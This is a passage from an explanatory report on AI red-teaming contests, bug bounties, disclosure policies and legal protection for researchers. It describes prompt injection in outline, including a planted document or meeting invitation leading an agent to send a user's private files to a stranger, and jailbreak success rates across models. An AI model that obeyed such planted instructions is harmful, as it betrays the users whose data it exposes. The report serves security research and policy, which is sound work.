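Attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked widely on the other models. The 276 that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier, and also that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

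Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits something more fundamental about how models follow instructions. They may be right, but the pattern could have a simpler explanation. An attack strong enough to beat a well-defended model would also beat less well-defended ones, even if it exploited nothing fundamental. Contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it to others, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they were. The sample of 44 attacks is small, particularly if only a few people wrote them.

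A criminal who finds a way past the most resistant model can probably use it on many other products. A developer with a weaker model can also benefit, by testing it against attacks that beat a stronger one. The attacks collected in the first contest also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part. With one attempt per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios.

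The one-way pattern also affected what the second contest's organisers could safely publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B that had failed on every closed model (one that its developer keeps on its own servers). Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the openly available ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything.

### What $3 or $5 buys

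Prize money came to about $3 per successful attack in the first contest and about $5 in the second. These amounts are very low, but they don't measure the cost of finding a flaw.

The same flaw can produce hundreds of successful attacks. The Arena's rules normally forbid contestants to share attacks until the organisers have awarded all the prizes. This keeps the contest fair, but it also lets ten people find the same weakness separately, and the organisers will then count it at least ten times. Prizes for the total number of successes encourage each of them to use it again.

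The result depends heavily on the unit. In the first contest, contestants beat every model in every scenario, which makes 968 combinations at about $177 each. In the second, eight scenarios required models to process images, which three models could not do. That left at most 457 combinations to beat, so each one that contestants did beat cost at least $88. The organisers of the second contest also sorted all the attempts into 27 general kinds of attack, which works out at nearly $1,500 per kind. None of these figures is the cost of a distinct flaw either, because a combination may contain several flaws, the same flaw may appear in dozens of combinations, and researchers already knew some of the 27 kinds of attack before the contest began.

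Recent work on automated attacks shows why the difference matters to a developer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack programs against the same small model. One program produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The team then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had been trained on.

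The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Attacks succeeded against it on 19 of 40 tasks at its weakest, compared with 11 for the other copy. That difference could be luck, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think the attack programs kept rewording a few successful ideas, so the larger collection had more attacks but hardly any more variety. Human contestants may be more inventive than these programs, but contests also give them a reason to repeat what works.

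Prize money also leaves out most of the cost. Gray Swan had to build the scenarios, run the models and pay its staff, and the UK AI Security Institute supplied people to hear appeals. Most importantly, it leaves out the contestants' unpaid work. If each of the 1.8 million attempts in the first contest took one minute, contestants worked 30,000 hours for an average of less than $6 an hour. More than nine in ten received no money.

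### Old scores and a new contest

Developers have since replaced the models in both contests, so the scores are a poor basis for choosing a product in December 2026. In the first contest, attacks succeeded in 1.47% of chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the lowest rate, and 6.49% of chats with Llama 3.3 70B, the highest. In the second, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores were already becoming outdated when the second set appeared. In the reruns, 16% of the selected attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers had added, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

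More capable models were not reliably safer. In the second contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Across all the models, higher scores on that test went with slightly lower attack success rates, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

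Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with IPI Black, an indirect prompt injection contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize fund of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios weekly until November 2. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the results.

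Because agents can now do much more, Gray Swan's new rules require a person to direct each agent and bar anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The company and outside testers also attack the simulated environments to see whether an agent could get out. Contestants on the public site attack models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes without safeguards, which are open only to vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

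A later contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from November 16 to 27. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports success rates per attempt from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This contest counted each message from a contestant as an attempt, while the earlier contests counted a whole chat, so the 0.3% does not show that GPT-6.1 Terra is safer than Claude Opus 4.5 was.

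Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In 2024, contestants could usually get past even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, because contestants have to understand its tools and environment as well as the conversation. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people interested.

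Fredrikson sells expert testing, so he has a commercial reason to call experts scarce. But figures that Gray Swan published, apparently for Hazard Hunt, fit his account. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants made at least one successful attack. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

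## What do bug bounties for AI systems pay for, and what do they leave out?

Gray Swan's contests ended after a few weeks, but a bug bounty can stay open for years. Bug hunters tend to look for the flaws a developer has offered to pay for, since few people will spend weeks on one that earns them nothing.

### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher discovers that a document planted by a stranger can make ChatGPT's agent send its user's private files to that stranger. The researcher first has to check whether OpenAI pays for this kind of flaw and what testing it allows. OpenAI runs its security bounty through a company called Bugcrowd, and its 2024 rules let people test only on their own accounts, so the researcher would set up two accounts and play both attacker and victim. Anyone who comes across other people's data must stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. OpenAI offers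 safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules.

The researcher then writes a report explaining how to reproduce the attack and what harm it could do. OpenAI's staff triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real and new, and how serious it is. Since March 2026 the company has run a second public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Staff may move a report from one programme to the other (OpenAI, 2026), and the two pay very different amounts.

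Under the 2024 security rules, staff first rate flaws on Bugcrowd's standard severity scale, but OpenAI can change a rating if it thinks the flaw is more or less likely to cause harm. It promises a detailed explanation when it lowers a rating. Flaws in the bottom category, "informational", earn nothing. OpenAI gives credit only to the first person to report a flaw, and only if the report leads it to change its code or configuration.

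The researcher must also keep the details secret until OpenAI agrees to their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. That is often enough time to patch ordinary software, but it may not be if the fix requires retraining the model.

### What each developer pays for

OpenAI pays its largest bounties for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI gives them for well-documented reports and, through a five-tier loyalty scheme, to returning researchers. It will also run short campaigns that pay separate bonuses to people who test newly launched features.

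OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) had already announced an increase in the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. For most bounty hunters, the more important change in November 2026 was below that level, where the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

The safety bounty covers agents hijacked by planted text, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around account bans. According to SecurityWeek, when it opened it offered up to $7,500 for severe problems that researchers could reproduce consistently and suggest a fix for. That is a quarter of the current maximum reward, before bonuses, for a critical flaw in ChatGPT's ordinary software, though a customer whose files are stolen is probably harmed just as much by either kind of flaw.

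OpenAI and Anthropic each run another programme for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000.

Google has a separate bounty for its AI products. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by early June 2026, puts the top reward at $20,000. The amount depends on both the flaw and the product, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research assistant. Microsoft pays for flaws in its Copilot assistants. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, both companies have also extended their bounties to outside open-source code that affects their cloud services.

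| Programme | Main scope | Top payment | Entry | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security | Conventional security flaws | $100,000 ($172,000 with bonuses) | Open | Excluded |
| OpenAI Safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information | $7,500 | Open | Excluded |
| OpenAI Bio | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | By application | Paid |
| Anthropic Model Safety | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 | By application | Paid |
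| Google AI | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of models | $20,000 | Open | Excluded |
| Microsoft Copilot (2025 rules) | Security flaws in Copilot assistants | $30,000 | Open | Excluded if they affect only the attacker |

Both biology programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. There is good reason for this secrecy, since publishing a working method of extracting information about biological weapons would be dangerous. But it leaves the public dependent on Anthropic to learn how many universal jailbreaks people have found and how long the company took to deal with them.

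### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

In its 2024 rules, OpenAI argued that safety problems in models do not suit a bounty because they are not separate bugs that somebody can fix directly, and dealing with them often takes substantial research. OpenAI asked people to report these problems through a form instead, without payment.

Many jailbreaks are also trivial. The examples in the safety bounty's rules are making a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. If OpenAI paid even $50 for each of these, people could easily produce large numbers of them.

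But OpenAI will pay $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, which is no easier to patch than any other. The stakes are higher in biology, and the biology programmes also have a clear test of success. The jailbreak has to get the model to answer a fixed set of harmful questions. OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 had five. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale. Staff can therefore compare two reports without arguing about what counts as harmful. This suggests that OpenAI's original objection was too broad. A developer can run a bounty for jailbreaks if it decides in advance what a successful one must do.

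The fixed questions also narrow the search. Because they are about biology, someone who gets a model to give detailed help with breaking into a company's network would probably earn nothing from either programme. Anthropic's first programme of this kind, in August 2024, covered cybersecurity and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Both companies still run occasional campaigns on particular topics, but researchers can't count on one being open when they find a flaw.

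Entry requirements narrow these bounties further. Anthropic (2025) limited an earlier bounty on its classifiers to people it had invited, explaining that this would let it respond to them promptly. That is reasonable, and Anthropic now gives those it accepts free access to a version of its latest model for testing. But Gray Swan's most successful contestant in 2024 was a lawyer, and a lawyer with no record in security might well have struggled to get in. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes letting newcomers demonstrate their skills in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

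### The 50% rule

OpenAI's safety bounty has an unusual condition for hijacked agents. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

The 50% threshold measures how reliable an attack is, which is only one part of how much harm it can do. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and a criminal emails it to 10,000 people whose AI agents read their mail. About 500 of those agents would do what the criminal wants, but the attack wouldn't meet the threshold. An attack that works 50% of the time but can reach only 20 people would meet it, and would succeed about ten times.

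The criminal can also send the same person several emails. If each has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 14 works is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. A researcher could argue that the 14 emails together are a single attack that meets the threshold. OpenAI's announcement doesn't define an attempt, so it is unclear whether this argument would succeed.

The argument for the rule is that rare effects take a lot of work to verify. If an attack works half the time, someone who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 5% of the time, they need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one success, and at 1% they need 299. They then have to repeat the tests after the fix, because a few failed attempts in a row would be weak evidence that the fix worked. Each try may involve resetting a mailbox and checking everything the agent did.

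False reports make this worse. Five failed attempts are a good reason to reject a report of an attack that supposedly works half the time, but if the claimed success rate is 5%, staff could spend a day on a flaw that never existed.

This takes work, but a developer doesn't have to do all of it. A program can run 59 tries overnight, and a researcher can supply recordings. Ten successes in 200 recorded tries would be convincing evidence that an attack was not a fluke, even at a success rate of only 5%.

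OpenAI seems to accept some of this. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes the programme's detailed rules, under which OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher has to prove that the result was not a one-off. The 5% attack might therefore earn a reward, at OpenAI's discretion. But a researcher who has read only the announcement would probably not bother to report it, and one who has also read the rules would have to do a lot of extra work without knowing whether OpenAI would pay.

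According to the essay, 50% is far too high, and one successful attempt might be enough. That goes too far for most hijacks, because staff would have to investigate every accident. The argument is stronger where a single success could be disastrous, as with instructions for a weapon. A more sensible rule for hijacks would account for how often the attack works, how many people an attacker could reach, and how much each of them could lose.

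The threshold will also exclude more attacks as models improve. If better training cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 20%, the attack falls outside the bounty's ordinary scope, but a criminal can still use it by sending it to many people. A fall in the number of rewards could therefore mean that a product has become safe, or only that attacks on its remaining flaws succeed less often.

### Six rewards and a $250 average

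The same essay reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had paid for only six flaws since it started in July 2025, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the essay, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possibilities it raises are that too few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects.

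The start date needs correcting, or at least explaining. OpenAI announced the public programme on March 25, 2026, at most ten weeks before the essay appeared. Six rewards in that time is a modest start, but the same number would look much worse over nearly a year.

A few days after the launch, Quinn found that the programme's Bugcrowd page listed two rewards, with an average payment of $500. The average for the three months before the essay was $250, which is also the minimum payment. If both sets of figures are right, OpenAI must have paid the first two rewards before that period, which means before early March, when it had not yet announced the programme. That would fit a private trial, which might also explain the July 2025 date. On this reading, OpenAI rewarded at most four flaws after the public launch, each with the minimum payment.

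The low average is less damning than it looks, because the security bounty's average was also low. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, that programme had rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and the launch of the safety bounty, or 11 to 12 a month. Its average payment over three months was $590.95. At the usual pace, that comes to about $20,000 for the quarter, when OpenAI was advertising up to $100,000 for a single flaw. OpenAI has since raised the security payments, but the highest advertised payment is still a poor guide to what a hunter can expect to earn.

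### Why hunters move on

Hunters found 14 flaws in the first 24 hours of OpenAI's security bounty and earned an average of $1,287.50 for each, according to Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*. The programme has rewarded fewer than 14 flaws in an average month since.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied bounties on HackerOne, which also hosts Anthropic's programme. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that a developer can hardly raise its payments fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws remain.

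Suppose a hunter is paid $1,000 per flaw and at first finds one every ten hours, earning $100 an hour. Once the easy flaws are gone, the next one takes 100 hours to find, and the hunter earns $10 an hour. The developer would have to pay $10,000 per flaw to restore the original wage. A fourfold increase like OpenAI's would raise it to only $40 an hour.

Maillart and colleagues also identify a conflict between developers and hunters. Developers want a large crowd because different people notice different things, but a larger crowd makes each hunter less likely to be the first to report a flaw.

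Returns did not diminish in this way in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, probably because contestants could score repeatedly with one method. A bounty normally pays only for the first report of a flaw, so hunters have to find a new method to get paid again.

AI products may also hold hunters' interest longer than ordinary software does, because each new model changes which attacks work and each new tool gives an agent another way to fail. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to run campaigns on newly launched features, which bring hunters back while there are easy flaws to find and before many customers rely on the feature. The loyalty scheme gives experienced hunters a reason to stay after the easy flaws are gone.

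### The flood of AI-written reports

A bounty works only if writing a report takes enough effort to discourage guesses. A guess isn't worth two days of a person's work, but it may be worth sending in when an AI model can produce a plausible report in minutes.

Suppose each automated report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $250. The sender makes an average profit of $1.50 per report, so they have a reason to send as many as possible. If the developer's staff take half an hour to check each report, at $60 an hour, the developer will spend $3,000 checking 100 reports to find one flaw worth $250. These numbers are invented, but developers have faced the same problem.

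Google described a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" to its open-source bounty in March 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws.

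On July 27, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, cut its public bug bounty payments by at least half at every level of severity, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It now pays the public $10,000 for a critical flaw, down from between $20,000 and more than $30,000. At the same time, GitHub (2026) set up a permanent programme for invited researchers, who receive at least $30,000 for a critical flaw and $1,000 for a minor one, for which the public receives $250. Newcomers can submit up to four reports while they establish a record.

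The limit makes guessing less worthwhile, because somebody with four chances has to choose them carefully. It is also fairly lenient on genuine newcomers, who can qualify for the invited group with one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium ones or seven minor ones. But a person who only ever finds one important flaw will now earn much less for it, and such people are part of the reason for opening a bounty to the public.

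Google's stricter rules didn't solve its problem, and on October 1 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which had paid between $100 and $31,337. Google said there had been a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It will still handle earlier reports and new ones about the software supply chain (how code is built and distributed), and it expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027. The freeze prevents a lot of wasted work, but it also turns away the minority of reports that are valid.

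Both programmes deal largely with ordinary software, and Google sends reports closely linked to its AI products to the separate AI bounty, so their experience isn't evidence that bounties for AI systems have been flooded in the same way. But these bounties are open to the same abuse, and an invented report about a hijacked agent could take longer to disprove than one about ordinary code, because a real attack may also fail most of the time. Developers who receive many such reports will be tempted to keep reliability thresholds like OpenAI's, or to raise them.

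AI can also help with the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if there were only 2,000 findings, fewer than one in 20 became a report. The volunteers who maintain those projects would otherwise have had to sort through the rest.

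Developers increasingly use the same tools on their own products. Keverenge reports that a Google agent called PageBreak has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's web applications. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If this removes most of the easy flaws, outsiders will have to look for harder ones, and developers will have to pay more for each. That may be why OpenAI raised its payments a few months after GitHub cut its public ones. Both companies now reserve their largest rewards for people who repeatedly send good reports.

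## How does a report reach someone who can fix the flaw?

Bounties cover only some flaws, and many people who find a flaw want it fixed even if nobody pays them. The usual procedure in computer security is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company responsible, which gets an agreed time to fix it, usually 90 days, before the finder publishes the details. The secrecy stops criminals from learning about the flaw before there is a fix, and a company that expects publication can't put the work off forever. Research on ordinary software, which Longpre and colleagues review in their FLARE-AI study, found that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches.

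If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can pass the report to them and help them agree on when to publish. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Whose flaw is it?

This procedure assumes the finder knows which company to write to. Suppose a small firm sells an email assistant that runs on another company's model and uses a third company's tool to read calendars. A stranger plants instructions in a meeting invitation, and the assistant follows them and sends the stranger its user's private files. The model's developer could train the model to resist such instructions better, the small firm could make the assistant ask the user before it sends files, and the tool's maker could label text that comes from strangers. The finder knows only that the files were sent, and each company can reasonably blame the other two.

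To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, its version and how the finder accessed the model. People use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or an open text box where the finder can add the rest.

The finder may not know which version of the model they attacked, since a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. If the attack later stops working, the company may have fixed the flaw, or the attack may have failed by chance.

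Agreeing on a publication date is also harder when one attack works on several companies' models. If four companies fix the flaw within 90 days and a fifth doesn't, publishing puts the fifth's customers at risk. Waiting removes the pressure on that company to act, and keeps the details from other developers who may have the same flaw without knowing it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors.

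### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from lists of products in nine AI categories, published by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts. They found a policy or at least a contact for 168 companies, and nothing for the other 96.

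One study classed 46 of 264 companies (17%) as proactive because they explain how to report AI flaws. Another 115 (44%) were silent, which means they accept reports but their policies don't mention AI. The remaining 103 (39%) were restrictive.

That last label is a little misleading, because only seven of the 103 companies, including Tripadvisor, explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all, even for ordinary software bugs, which looks more like neglect than a decision about AI.

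A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor's policy did not mention them, but the company had patched one that let planted instructions run code on a user's computer. And 49 of the companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws use bounty platforms whose forms let people select an AI vulnerability. But the finder still has to guess whether the company will treat the report as valid.

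The proactive group also includes companies that send AI reports to a separate channel with no reward. Piao and colleagues count only nine companies as active supporters, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Among companies that excluded certain AI flaws, eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, and five objected that it could not be reproduced reliably. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. These are good reasons not to promise a payment or a quick fix, but weaker reasons to refuse a report, since a developer can learn from a flaw that it can't yet repair.

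The 17% figure probably overstates how well prepared companies are in general. The study left out businesses that simply put a chatbot on their website, and a preliminary look suggested that these businesses had not yet addressed AI flaws. But policies were changing quickly. At least 20 companies made AI-related changes in 2024, and OpenAI opened its public safety bounty after the study.

### One form for many recipients

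A finder who writes to every company may still get no answer. Piao and colleagues recall that two security researchers, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, reported a flaw in several commercial language systems. They received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. Three let the finder stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields, compared with 53 in the form for ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. A long form helps the recipient reproduce the flaw, but it makes busy people give up on reporting it.

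Only CERT and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients told the researchers that this information was critical for deciding what to deal with first. A flaw already on social media needs attention today, but one reported privately may be able to wait a week.

After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a single form that connects existing reporting systems rather than replacing them. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system stops the ordinary report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear.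 Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

The system then suggests recipients based on the products the finder has named, which can include developers, CERT and incident databases. The finder chooses among them, and the system sends each one the same report in a format the recipient's software can read. Finders who prefer to contact companies themselves can download the report instead, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

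This would help with the email assistant, because the finder could notify all three companies at once without working out who was at fault. But the companies could still ignore the report or blame each other, and telling more people about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found before. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and it does not prepare the reports that regulators may require from companies.

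### A trial at DEF CON

Someone also has to judge the reports. In August 2024, the organisers of DEF CON's second public event on generative AI tested how this might work. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports, and a panel that included the model's developers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

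Participants had to show that OLMo did not match its model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. The panel considered whether each problem was important, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide attempts that didn't support their case.

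One bad answer was not enough evidence against a model card. A prize-winner from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If the claim were true, 20 such questions would produce at most one failure on average, and four or more failures less than 2% of the time. Four failures in 20 would be fairly good evidence against the card, as long as the participant had not chosen those questions because they had already made the model fail.

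Most participants were used to ordinary hacking, where one successful attack is enough to prove a flaw. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, often because they contained only a single example of a known weakness. To keep people interested, it began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for single examples at the end of the first day.

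The initial rejections frustrated one security engineer, as did the panel's later change to the rules. He went on to earn $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The CSET researcher won the prize for the best single report by showing that OLMo would give legal advice and invent details of laws that did not exist. The report's first version had eight examples, and the panel asked for 20. The organisers then added a warning to the model card that the model is no substitute for a qualified professional. The warning helps businesses that read the card before building a product, but it didn't stop the model from inventing laws.

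The panel often found it hard to decide whether an answer was harmful, because that could depend on why the user had asked or on what was illegal or taboo in the user's country. For some reports, the panel needed a lawyer or someone who could identify a dangerous chemical. It also struggled with answers in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day it required reports in English. That was sensible for a two-day event, but a developer with customers around the world would miss a lot of flaws if it accepted only English reports.

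The panel also had trouble identifying the faulty component. OLMo had a separate filter called WildGuard, which the panel discovered, while reading the reports, was more permissive than expected. When the filter flagged a request, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, but did not block the answer itself. Participants did not know this, and many of their reports partly reflected how the organisers had connected the two programs. The developers noticed this only after reports came in, so an outsider with a customer's access has little chance of working out which part of a product failed.

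### The legal risk to researchers

Unlike the participants at DEF CON, who had permission to attack the model, people who test a released product on their own initiative often don't have permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of seven AI companies and found that their terms of service commonly prohibited the kind of testing that exposes weak safeguards.

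In the United States, a company could try to sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that bans getting around technical protections. It isn't clear how well either law applies to someone who types unusual requests into a chatbot. The closest AI example in the 2024 paper is a copyright case in which OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence.

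Losing an account is a more immediate danger. The researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. These cases come mainly from the researchers' own circle, so they don't show how common suspensions are. But a scientist who needs the same account for other work may be unwilling to take even a small risk of losing it. Some researchers chose safer topics or told only close contacts what they had found.

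Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do good-faith research within its disclosure policy, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, would let them appeal a suspension, and would restore access if it had made a mistake. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for the agreed period and avoid harming users.

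In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counts as good faith. A promise to protect good-faith researchers means little if the company can withdraw it after reading an embarrassing report. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance instead refers disagreements to common practice in security research, which at least gives the researcher a standard to cite.

A company also can't promise that prosecutors won't charge a researcher. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't clearly cover research on a model's harmful answers. HackerOne (2024) welcomed the department's support for extending such protection to AI. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne still had no further guidance in January 2026.

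Developers have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it is not entirely clear what these terms cover. Another version of the proposal, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, notes that Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models but made no explicit legal promise. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. Such a clause may protect only conventional security research.

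HackerOne (2026) has since published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms and to support them if somebody else brings a claim. HackerOne did not name any adopters when it announced the safe harbour. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, so even if the company that makes the email assistant adopted it, the model's developer or the maker of the calendar tool could still sue a researcher.

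Developers have reasons to be cautious, since a researcher and a criminal may send a model the same forbidden requests, and a criminal who loses an account can claim to have been doing research. OpenAI vets applicants to its outside testing network. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication to avoid harm to its customers, and to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists.

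That last rule is harder to apply to a model than to ordinary software, because one successful attack is rarely enough to prove a flaw. The DEF CON panel wanted hundreds of samples for its larger payments. A researcher who collects enough evidence to convince the developer may therefore worry that they have broken its rules.

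## Which flaws come to light only after release?

Before release, testers usually attack a product for a few days or weeks, often with invented data. After release, customers connect it to their real mail, files and software, leave it running for hours, and ask it for things the developer didn't think of. Customers also far outnumber testers, so a flaw too rare to appear in testing may turn up every day.

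Two products that are each safe alone can be unsafe when connected, for example if one accepts messages from strangers and the other can send files out of the company. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 with ten products to 435 with thirty. A developer can test the most common pairs, but its customers will set up plenty of others.

Tests also tend to be short. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena covered only attacks that work in a single exchange, but a real attacker can spread an attack over weeks so that each request looks harmless. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), discusses attacks in which somebody used a stolen account or access key against the customer who owned it. Anthropic caught several of these only by looking across many requests over time.

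Real attackers also have much more to gain than contestants in the Arena, who earned about $5 per successful attack. Thieves spent months breaking into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and took $6.34 billion, partly through its internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

### Flaws that outside researchers find

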